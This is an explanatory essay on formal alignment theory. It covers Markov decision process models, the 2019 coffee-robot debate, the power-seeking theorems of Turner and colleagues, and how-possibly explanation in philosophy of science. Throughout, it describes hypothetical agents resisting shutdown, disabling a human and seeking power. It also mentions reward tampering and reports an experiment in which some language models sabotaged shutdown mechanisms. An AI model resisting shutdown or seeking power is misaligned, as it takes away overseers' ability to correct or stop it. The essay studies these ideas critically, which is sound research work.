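# How-Possibly Models and Existence Proofs in Formal Alignment Theory

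## Background: agents, rewards and formal results about misbehaviour

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Formal alignment theory studies this problem through mathematical proof. A theorist writes a small mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings, then derives what the agent will do, or what no agent could do. Since the mid-2010s, theorists have proved results in which the agent misbehaves by gathering power, resisting shutdown or tampering with its own reward.

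These descriptions are idealized models, in which theorists deliberately omit or falsify much of the subject to make it easier to analyse. The real system they hope to learn about is called the target system. Here it is a trained AI system, such as a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. The idealized model differs greatly from its target, and may have only four states and an agent that never makes a mistake.

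### Markov decision processes

Much of this theory is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard framework for reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual definition of an MDP, which has five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, or situations the agent can face, and A is the set of actions it can take. P gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward function r assigns a number to each state and action, and so defines what counts as doing well. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

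Suppose a robot's only task is to fetch coffee. A person in the room will switch it off on the way with probability p. The robot can press a button that disables the person. Pressing it takes one time step.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go | Coffee with probability 1 − p, Off with probability p | 1 on reaching Coffee, otherwise 0 |
| Start | press | Clear | 0 |
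| Clear | go | Coffee | 1 |
| Coffee or Off | none | the run ends | 0 |

The process is "Markov" because the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. If the person grew more suspicious with every errand, the theorist would have to add states that record the number of past errands.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in every state. This robot has two policies without randomness, which are to go straight for the coffee and to press the button first. It has infinitely many that mix the two. To compare policies one needs the return, the sum of the rewards along a run with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

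G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Because the outcome depends on chance, policies are compared by their expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go. Going straight brings the reward at the first step with probability 1 − p, so its expected return is 1 − p. Pressing first brings the reward for certain but one step later, so its expected return is γ. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the expected returns are 0.8 and 0.9, and a robot that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin has an expected return of 0.85. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and here it is to press first, which disables the person.

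If p is 0.05 instead, going straight returns 0.95, and the optimal robot leaves the person alone. In general, pressing the button is strictly better exactly when p is greater than 1 − γ. With no discounting (γ = 1, which is legitimate when every run ends), any chance of a switch-off makes the button worth pressing.

Two features of the framework matter when applying results to real systems. First, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call optimality an ideal that agents can only approximate. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that solving it exactly with the standard equations would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Second, they always place the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent can't change it at will, because the reward defines the task. An agent may know exactly how its reward is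 computed and still be unable to change that computation.

Theorists have used this framework and related ones to model three kinds of misbehaviour. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, information, open options or other means to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent fails to defer to shutdown if it prevents or ignores the instruction to shut down, or if it goes out of its way to cause that instruction. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the agent's reward signal. To model it, a theorist has to drop the textbook rule that the agent cannot alter this process.

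The coffee robot fails to defer to shutdown. It also seeks power if the term is read broadly, as in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), which treats self-preservation as one way of keeping the power to pursue one's goals.

### The exchange of 2019

The coffee robot comes from an argument on Facebook. On September 26, 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They held that people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance because intelligence and dominance went together in the evolution of primates. They argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people set. They added that the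 link between intelligence and dominance is loose even among animals, since female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy.

LeCun shared the article, and a commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then put the objection into mathematics. According to the transcript in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described an MDP in which the only reward comes from coffee, a human has some probability "however small" of switching the agent off, and a button disables the human. The optimal agent presses the button, although nobody has given it hatred, a wish for power or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". He gave no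 discount factor, but in the four-state version above, the claim holds for every nonzero probability only when γ = 1. For any γ below 1, the discount on coffee that arrives one step late outweighs a small enough risk of being switched off.

LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it irrelevant. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, just as carmakers would have to be to leave out the brakes. Adding such a term does change what the coffee robot does. With a penalty of 0.3 for pressing the button, and p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 as before, pressing first returns 0.6 and going straight returns 0.8, so the robot leaves the person alone.

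But suppose the robot can also lock the door on the person, which again takes one step, and nobody thought to penalise that. Locking the door returns 0.9, and the problem is back. Richard Mallah made the general point in the thread that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. LeCun replied that people must be able to update objectives as soon as bad effects show, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximizing clicks. Russell took the same episode as evidence for his side, since a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and noticed afterwards. By this stage the two were arguing about how reliably designers find and repair their omissions, which a four-state model does not address.

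Zador instead asked who had established that disabling the human was optimal. Humans might retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves, and a robot strong enough to ignore all that would have endless other ways to stay on. He thought the scenarios in which killing people is the best plan were "close to a set of measure 0", meaning that a random draw from the possibilities would almost never hit one. Russell replied that the solution was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it, and that changing the problem was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the twos might have been a three. Zador responded that 642 and −638 are a correct answer to a request for two numbers that add up to 4, but nobody would call them a natural one.

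Russell and Zador were each right about the claim they were making. Russell had shown that an environment of a certain kind exists, while Zador was talking about how common such environments are, and neither had offered evidence beyond intuition on that question. Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning researcher who moderated much of the discussion, attributed the remaining disagreement to different attitudes to risk. In his view, LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance that people can solve the alignment problem, but Russell would not.

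LeCun also wrote that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. He said that engineers trained systems on an objective in advance, and the systems then carried out their task with no regard to it. Autonomous systems have since arrived. Tarsney describes language agents that turn a user's request into a plan, carry it out and adjust it to feedback. Their arrival doesn't settle whether a system trained on an objective goes on to pursue it. The MDP framework doesn't settle this either, because it defines an optimal policy as one that maximizes reward.

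*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites the article by LeCun and Zador for the view that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating machines as human. The paper tries to clarify the dispute with theorems.

### Four forms a result can take

A formal result about misbehaviour usually has one of four logical forms, which differ in what would prove or refute them. In much of the 2019 thread, people answer a claim of one form with a claim of another.

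Some formal results make only the modest claim that there is an environment in which an agent misbehaves. Proving this takes one environment and a correct calculation, and Russell's MDP is a clear example. Other environments in which the agent behaves well do not refute the claim, which is why Zador's example of humans who retaliate did not persuade Russell.

Every finite discounted MDP has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. This theorem covers every member of a class, so a single exception would refute it. Claims about misbehaviour are rarely true in every case. In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell had said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. An MDP with four states is enough for a counterexample. If the reward is moved from Coffee to Off, the robot's best policy is to walk past the person,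 who may switch it off. Russell's remark is defensible as a claim about most goals, but that claim requires some way of counting goals.

Some formal results show that a behaviour is optimal in most cases, given a particular way of counting cases. Suppose a robot can come to rest in the kitchen, in the library or in the Off state, and someone places a single unit of reward on one of the three. The best policy avoids Off in two of the three placements, which is most of them if each placement counts once. If designers put the reward on Off nine times out of ten, the count would still be correct, but a prediction based on it would usually be wrong. Turner and colleagues proved far more general results of this form, the best known of the power-seeking theorems, in which avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in many environments. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,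 the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems do not establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

"No agent meets all these conditions." Return to the coffee robot, with no discounting and some positive chance of a switch-off. No robot can satisfy all of the following:

- it gets reward for coffee and for nothing else;
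- it follows an optimal policy;
- it leaves the button alone.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. A robot that meets the first two presses the button. A robot that cares only about coffee but acts suboptimally can go straight to the coffee without pressing the button. If the designers add a penalty larger than p for pressing the button (LeCun's safeguard term), an optimal robot will not press it. An impossibility result therefore always leaves open which condition to give up, and someone who never wanted one of the conditions can accept the proof without worry. Refuting the result would require an agent that meets all the conditions.

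### From a proof to a trained system

Two pairs of terms help in stating what such results are evidence for. A how-possibly explanation describes how something could come about, whether or not it does come about that way, while a how-actually explanation describes how it does come about. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, traces the how-possibly notion to William Dray's work on historical explanation in the 1950s. An existence claim holds that at least one case of some kind exists. A prevalence claim concerns how often something happens in a population of cases, and it means little unless that population is specified.

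Experiments on trained systems have made these distinctions more pressing. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) discuss one such experiment in *Position*, a review of the evidence for human-like misbehaviour in AI systems. In that study, by Schlatter and colleagues, some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such results may not yet separate self-preservation from these simpler explanations.

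The coffee robot is relevant to that dispute because an incentive to finish the task is close to Russell's mechanism, which never involved a survival drive. A model that misreads its instructions is doing something else, and calculating optimal policies cannot show which of the two happened in a given run. Russell's MDP offers one possible explanation for the sabotage, and the experiments show that some trained systems do behave this way. Neither shows how often this happens in ordinary use. The remaining question is how much we learn about real systems by proving a result of one of these four forms.

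## Writing out what a theorem proves, with power-seeking as the example

People often encounter a theorem as a slogan. For the work of Turner and colleagues, the slogan is that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. In the paper, "most", "optimal" and "power" have technical meanings, and the claim holds only in environments that meet certain conditions. To work out what the result shows about trained systems, a reader first has to restate the claim with those meanings and conditions included.

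A small environment is enough for this. An agent begins in a state called Start. It can move to Off, the shutdown state, where it stays for good, or it can enter the Room. From the Room it can move to Desk, Window or Shelf, and it stays for good in whichever it picks.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues begin with an account of power that is prominent in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To get a number out of this, they take a state, work out how well an optimal agent could do from there under one reward function, and average the answer over many reward functions:

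POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s when the reward function is R, including the reward at s. The formula subtracts that reward because the agent is already in s and can't change it. The factor in front converts the discounted sum of future rewards into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

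Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At Off the agent gets Off's reward, which averages 1/2. From the Room it can choose the highest of three such rewards, which averages 3/4. So Off has power 1/2, the Room has power 3/4, and entering the Room seeks power relative to shutting down.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If all the reward is always on Off, Off has power 1 and the Room has power 0. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that would still hold if the distribution changed, so they needed a way to compare the options themselves.

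### Comparing sets of options

Each policy has a visit distribution, which lists the expected number of visits to every state, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9, an agent that shuts down at once makes 1 visit to Start and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to Off. An agent that heads for the Desk makes 1 visit to Start, 0.9 to the Room and 8.1 to the Desk. The policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The set of visit distributions available from a state is therefore a full list of what the agent can do from there, whatever the rewards are.

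A set X contains a copy of a set Y if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in Y into a member of X. In the example, with γ = 0.9, the options behind the Room do not contain a copy of shutting down. The agent visits two states if it shuts down and three on every route through the Room, so no relabelling can make the visit distributions match.

If we add a state called Powering Down between Start and Off, shutting down also produces the numbers 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Swapping Powering Down with the Room, and Off with the Desk, then gives an exact match. The options behind the Room now contain a copy of shutting down, as well as the Window and the Shelf. One extra step on the way to Off decides whether the condition holds, which is a little disconcerting. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy.

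The difficulty goes away if the agent is perfectly patient, meaning that it cares only about its average reward in the long run. The paper treats this as the case γ = 1. Such an agent can ignore the steps along the way, because its average reward depends only on the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state. In the original environment, without Powering Down, each of the agent's four options amounts to spending all its time in a single state, and swapping Off with the Desk turns the option of staying in one into the option of staying in the other.

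The conclusion also depends on how patient the agent is. If the reward is 3 at Off, 4 at the Desk and 0 everywhere else, the agent goes to the Desk only if γ is above 3/4, because it must first spend one unrewarded step in the Room. The paper's general result about shutdown covers the patient agent. The paper leaves to future work how far that result carries over to agents that discount slightly.

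### "Most" as a count

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by shuffling its values among the states. In the paper's sense, a comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the reverse. Ties count for neither side, and all members of an orbit have equal weight.

The theorems then follow from a way of pairing off the voters. Suppose the options at state s contain a copy of the options at state s′, and write φR for the reward function R after the swap of labels. If R favours s′, then

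V(s′, φR) ≤ V(s, R) < V(s′, R) ≤ V(s, φR)

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours s′. The last holds because, once the rewards have moved with the labels, the agent can earn from s anything it could previously have earned from s′. The first holds by the same argument with the swap reversed. Together, the inequalities show that φR favours s. Since the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, each reward function that favours s′ is matched with a different one that favours s, so at least as many favour s as favour s′.

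With an adjustment for the subtracted reward, this proves that states with more options tend to have more power. A version for actions proves that keeping options open tends to be optimal, provided also that the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of them. A version for long-run averages gives the result about shutdown.

### Eighteen assignments out of twenty-four

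The four final states in the example have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign them, and a patient agent goes to the state with reward 4. Each entry in the table lists the rewards of Off, Desk, Window and Shelf, in that order.

| Off is best | Swap Off and Desk | Swap Off and Window | Swap Off and Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
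| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

The agent shuts down in the 6 cases of the first column and avoids shutdown in the other 18. Start and the Room also have rewards, but these make no difference in the long run. Including them raises the total to 720 cases and leaves the ratio at three to one.

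The 2021 theorem guarantees less than the table shows. Its proof uses a single swap, which compares one column of avoiders with the first column, so it guarantees only that the avoiders are at least as numerous. The theorem applies to any finite MDP that the agent observes completely, and to any starting state from which the agent can ensure that it spends all its time, in the long run, in Off, and could instead do the same in at least one other state. Permuting the states turns any probability distribution over reward functions into a list of distributions. On this list, at least as many distributions make ending up outside Off more likely to maximize average reward as make ending up in Off more likely to do so.

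Suppose the designers again favour Off nine times out of ten, by picking a reward function from the first column, and otherwise pick evenly from the remaining 18. The agent then avoids shutdown 10% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers distributions as well as single reward functions. Permuting the final states turns the designers' distribution into four, one for each state that could be the 90% favourite. The designers' own distribution makes the agent avoid shutdown 10% of the time, and the other three make it do so about 97% of the time. The distributions that make the agent likely to avoid shutdown therefore outnumber the one that doesn't, as the theorem requires.

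Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" gives each member of an orbit equal weight, and that some members may be likelier than others to be specified in practice. They defend the count as a starting point for someone with no prior information, but concede that there is prior information, because designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but the proof does not address how hard it is to find them. Thorstad further objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them.

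### What the theorem leaves open

In the example, the agent shuts down by entering the Off state. No person tells it to shut down, and it has no action that would block such an instruction. The theorem is about which final state an agent steers towards, so it bears on resistance to people only where the environment contains a person who will otherwise switch the agent off and a way to stop them. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, without proving it, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, argues that disempowering humans could close options off, so the conjecture may not follow from a preference for open options.

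The paper also states that its agents are optimal and see the whole state of their environment. In most real tasks, an agent sees only part of the state, and even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The paper nonetheless says that its main conclusions should carry over.

People on the forums where Turner presented the work argued at greater length about which environments have the symmetries. One critic complained that readers had to absorb about twenty definitions to find out, and offered an example in which the agent can only move one way. Suppose there are five states in a row, and the fifth is shutdown. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state, but it can't go back. Staying in the first state keeps all five options open, so it is the most power-seeking choice. But a patient agent stays there only if the first state is the best of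 the five, which is true for one reward function in five, so most reward functions favour moving on.

Turner answered that the example breaks a condition of his result about actions, which requires the options that follow each action to be separate. In the example, an agent that stays put can still reach everything that lies ahead. His result about final states does apply, and it correctly says that four in five reward functions take the agent somewhere other than shutdown, so both men were right about the street. An appendix to the paper proves that, in general, an action that tends to seek power need not tend to be optimal.

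The critic raised reversible actions and cycles for related reasons. If the Room has a door back to Start, the agent can reach Off from the Room, so the two sets of options overlap. Turner replied that shutdown is a favourable case, since an agent can do nothing further once it is off. This reply works for the door, where Off is still the best final state in at most a quarter of the cases.

Relabelling works less well with cycles. If we replace the Room with a patrol, the agent alternates forever between a Hall and a Yard and can't stop in either. The patrol earns the average of the two states' rewards, and no relabelling turns time split between two states into time spent in one. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 9 and 0 to Off, Hall and Yard. The patrol averages 4.5 if Off gets 10, and 5 if Off gets 9, so a patient agent prefers shutdown in four of the six arrangements. With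 rewards of 10, 1 and 0, it prefers shutdown in only two. Because the preference in most arrangements depends on the reward values, an environment like this has no general tendency for the theorem to capture.

Chance causes a similar problem. The paper uses the video game Pac-Man as an illustration, with a "game over" screen as the shutdown state. The critic imagined a version in which a ghost moves at random. Dying at once leads with certainty to one particular final screen, but a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular later screen, because each screen shows the ghost's position, so the options no longer match exactly. Turner answered that a little irregular randomness would hardly stop agents from tending to stay alive. That is very plausible, but it is a judgement about cases outside the theorem, and the paper had already stated that irregular chance makes the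 symmetries hard to satisfy.

All these conditions limit the theorem's support for the broader idea of instrumental convergence. As Tarsney points out, that idea concerns a wide range of goals and situations, so a result that depends on substantial assumptions about either can give it only limited support.

### Retargetability

The pairing argument relies mainly on the agent's choice changing when the rewards change, and makes little use of the agent's optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from this point and considers any procedure that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. The procedure is retargetable n times over from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it selects from A, there are n permutations of the parameter that make it select from B instead, the permuted parameters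 are themselves allowed, and no two of them coincide. It follows that in every orbit the parameters that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to one.

The table above shows this with n = 3. Each of the 6 entries in the first column has three variants in its row, and all 18 variants are different, so the count is 18 to 6. Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether more symmetries would guarantee a stronger tendency, and the new theorem proved that they do.

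The theorem does not require the agent to be intelligent. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man's decision depends on a number from 1 to 6, and he runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. Five of the six numbers keep him alive, although nothing in the procedure resembles a goal. A procedure that runs him into the ghost whatever the number is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

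Some of their results cover learning. One example uses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that opens with a choice of five moves. A simple algorithm learns a one-move policy by trying the moves, estimating their rewards and settling on the best. In each orbit, the algorithm favours the other four moves for at least four times as many reward functions as it favours climbing down the ladder.

In the same example, the result depends on what one permutes. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only way to survive. If we permute the rewards of the five opening moves, most reward functions lead the agent to its death. If we permute the rewards of what it can reach later, most of them keep it alive, since a living agent can reach more. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction, and regard retargetability over moves as less worrying and less useful in practice. A claim about "most reward functions"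 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the rewards attach to.

The ability to explore becomes important over longer stretches of play. The 2015 reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room of the game, so no change to the rewards can send it elsewhere. A better explorer might learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword sends it out. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that advanced reinforcement learning will therefore tend to train agents that seek power. They label this as speculation, and it depends on training giving agents internal goals and on different rewards instilling different goals.

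### Rewards and the goals of trained agents

Turner came to doubt his earlier work mainly because training may not produce an agent that pursues reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, these adjustments shape how the network behaves in new situations but don't ensure that it will pursue reward there. The updated text of the 2021 paper states the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and adds that this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and untrue in others.

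Turner was harsher about *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post in which he had explained an early version of the theorems. In a note added on May 16, 2023, he called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it described what reward functions do so unrealistically that it could harm readers' intuitions. He considered the work on retargetability an improvement because it treats reward functions more realistically and does not require optimal policies.

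In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to close the gap between training rewards and goals. They assume that an agent learns some goal, in the form of a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with what the agent did. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

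Suppose the agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards in these unfamiliar states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so we can shuffle them and stay within the training-compatible set. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning gives a goal that doesn't. If n states can be used in this swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the figure is 3/4, as in the table.

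Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. The designers from the earlier example could object that training may favour goals under which deference to shutdown carries over to new situations, which would lower the probability without changing the share of goals. Krakovna and Kramar list uniform sampling among the assumptions they would like others to test, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

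Their list also includes the requirement that every reward be zero or more, which can determine whether the agent avoids shutdown. Their agent collects the reward for shutting down once, and then the run ends, whereas Turner and colleagues let the agent collect it forever. Suppose the new situation offers Off or one of three states where the agent can stay, with γ = 0.9, so that a reward collected forever is worth ten times the same reward collected once. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, Off is worth at most 4 and the best of the other states is worth at least 30. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements, which is more than the theorem guarantees. If the rewards are instead −1, −2, −3 and −4, as one might choose to give an agent a reason to finish quickly, Off is worth at least −4 and each of the other states is worth at most −10, so the agent shuts down in all 24.

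## Possible explanations and actual explanations

Even with all its conditions stated, a theorem can be used either to show that something could happen or to explain why it did. One researcher could cite Krakovna and Kramar's argument to support the claim that a trained agent might avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Another, whose agent blocked a shutdown command, could cite the same argument to explain the incident. Given its assumptions, the argument is enough to show what might happen. To explain the incident, the researcher would also need evidence about that agent, such as whether it had learned a goal and, if so, which one.

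Philosophers of science have argued about the difference between possible and actual explanations since the 1950s, mostly with examples from history and biology. Some hold that showing how something could happen is a distinct and complete kind of explanation. Others think it is an ordinary explanation that still lacks evidence. On the second view, a proof about an imaginary agent explains nothing until someone has studied a real one.

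### The fielder and the ladder

William Dray's main example in *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957) comes from a popular magazine. A radio announcer describes a long fly ball that is going to hit high on the centre-field fence, then reports that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high can't see how he did it, because they trust the announcer but know that nobody jumps twenty feet. The fielder had run up the ladder to a scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

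The ladder removes the listeners' reason for thinking the catch impossible. Dray called this explaining how-possibly. He contrasted it with explaining why-necessarily, which shows that an event had to happen. The answer about the ladder doesn't show this, since it gives no motive for the catch and no law from which anyone could have predicted it, and the fielder might still have dropped the ball.

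Historians do the same thing, in his view. The Earl of Strafford was influential and opposed the dissolution of the Short Parliament in 1640, yet the Privy Council decided to dissolve it. One historian's explanation is that Strafford arrived late at the meeting. His lateness shows how the decision could go through despite his opposition, but not why the council wanted a dissolution.

Dray expected critics to call such explanations incomplete. He granted that a listener who has heard about the ladder can still sensibly ask why the fielder made the catch, whereas someone who knows why it had to happen has no reason to ask how it could have happened. But he thought a critic who demands the full set of causes has changed the question, and he did not want a theory of explanation modelled on people "who insist on answering unasked questions".

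The coffee robot fits this pattern well. If machines have no survival instinct, as LeCun and Zador argued, it is puzzling that one would resist being switched off. Russell's MDP removes the puzzle, because a robot can collect its reward only while it is running. This explanation doesn't depend on knowing how often robots resist.

Dray also required that the platform really have been there. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *Understanding With Models*, discusses a 1968 reply to critics in which Dray separated true how-possibly explanations from merely possible ones. If there had been no platform at the ballpark, the story would still have relieved the listeners' puzzlement, but it would have been false. Russell described a mechanism that could exist. Whether a given language model has such a mechanism, for example a learned goal that it can achieve only while running, is a question about that model.

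### Explanations that lack evidence

Dray was writing against Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and earlier conditions. Hempel did not accept how-possibly explanation as a separate kind. He thought people sometimes need the information presented differently because of what they already believe, which is a fact about the audience. He did recognise what he called potential explanations, which have the right logical form but whose premises need not be true. As evidence for the premises accumulates, a potential explanation comes closer to being an established one.

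Verreault-Julien points out that many philosophers of biology have kept Dray's phrase but given it Hempel's meaning. David Resnik wrote in 1991 that how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ only in degree, because evidence comes in degrees. He still valued how-possibly explanations as a guide to what researchers should investigate next.

A year earlier, Robert Brandon had described the evidence biologists would need to fully support the claim that a trait is an adaptation. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, lists Brandon's five requirements. For the camel's hump, biologists would need evidence that natural selection acted on it, an account of what in the camels' surroundings made it useful, and evidence that offspring inherit it. They would also need to know how the ancestral populations were divided and interbred, and whether camels without humps came first.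 An explanation with evidence on two of the five is a how-possibly explanation, and it becomes a how-actually explanation when there is evidence on all five.

This is a sensible account of hypotheses, but it does not fit idealized models so easily. A hypothesis about camels may turn out to be true, but the four-state MDP cannot, since nobody supposes that a language model's environment has only four states. More evidence can support only a claim about real systems that a theorist draws from the MDP, and the theorist has to state that claim separately.

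Pearson argues that "how-possibly explanation" has more than one meaning, and that under some of them the explanation can be complete. People sometimes want to know whether a general approach suits what they hope to explain. In his investing analogy, someone who wants the largest possible retirement fund and can tolerate losses is right to choose an aggressive strategy, even if the particular shares do badly. Pearson's scientific example is Wilhelm His, a nineteenth-century biologist who built crude physical models of how animals develop.

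Much of the 2019 exchange can be read as an argument about approach in Pearson's sense. Russell defended the idea that incentives can explain resistance to shutdown. The coffee robot example supports that idea even if the true explanation of every recorded incident turns out to involve a different incentive.

### Global and local explanations

In 2010, Patrick Forber sided with Dray and divided how-possibly explanation into two kinds. In the passage that Verreault-Julien quotes, a global explanation answers the question "could some potential process produce evolutionary changes in idealized populations?" A local explanation shows that a known process could have produced an outcome biologists have observed in a real population, consistently with what they know about that population. A how-actually explanation shows exactly why the outcome occurred.

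The Hawk-Dove model, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, is a global case. Animals often settle contests by display, with little harm, which is puzzling if selection favors individuals that win. In the model, two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight until one is hurt, and Doves display but retreat from a fight. Suppose the resource adds 2 units of reproductive success and an injury subtracts 10. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning or being hurt, so they average (2 − 10)/2 = −4. Two Doves average 1.

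| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk receives | −4 | 2 |
| Dove receives | 0 | 1 |

If one animal in ten is a Hawk, Hawks average 1.4 and Doves 0.9, so Hawks spread. If half are Hawks, Hawks average −1 and Doves 0.5, so Hawks decline. The two do equally well when one animal in five is a Hawk, and the population settles there. Restraint can therefore survive even though selection acts only on individuals. The argument does not describe any real species, so a biologist could not refute it by finding one that always fights to the death.

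The camel's hump needs a local explanation. The hump is real and natural selection is a known process, but the history is speculative. For example, the camels' ancestors may have lived through long seasons with little food, and those with more stored fat survived. Biologists can propose only histories that fit what they know about camels. Palaeontologists have found remains of a giant camel in Canada's High Arctic, so the lean season could have been a polar winter or a desert drought. Both histories are acceptable local explanations until evidence rules one out. Rudyard Kipling's children's story, in which the camel gets its hump by saying "Humph!", is not acceptable because no known process could produce a hump that way.

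Forber called local explanations just-so stories and saw no harm in them as long as people recognise them as such. His critics have worried more about global explanations. Thomas Reydon described these as "genuine explanations in need of explananda", meaning that they still lack a phenomenon to explain. That description fits Russell's 2019 coffee robot rather well, since he had no recorded sabotage to explain. Researchers have since recorded sabotage in the shutdown experiments, and people now use Russell's mechanism in local explanations, which he was not offering.

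The theorems of Turner and colleagues are also global, despite the word "most", because their premises include no observed behaviour of any trained system.

### What "possible" means

Verreault-Julien's notation makes these disagreements easier to locate. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", and a how-possibly explanation has the form "possibly (p because q)". Let p be that a language model sabotages its shutdown mechanism, and q that its training rewarded finishing tasks. The how-possibly claim holds only if p, q and the link between them are all possible. If q were instead that the model's designers painted the server room blue, p and q would each still be possible, but q could not explain p.

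Often only the link between p and q is in doubt. Researchers may have seen the sabotage and know how the developers trained the model, but not know whether such training can lead to such behaviour. A formal result can help answer that question, even though it adds nothing to what they know about p or q.

*How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien 2018) argues that models give people reasons to believe explanatory claims about the world, but are not themselves explanations. This answers an objection from Raphael van Riel, who pointed out that many models contain things that could not exist and concluded that such models cannot describe possibilities. An agent that computes a perfect policy for an environment as complicated as the internet is an example of such a thing. Verreault-Julien replies that "possibly" applies to the claim about the world, and that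 a model with an impossible agent may still be evidence for that claim. He concedes that a model may be weaker evidence the further it departs from what could exist, and he takes no side on what makes a model good evidence.

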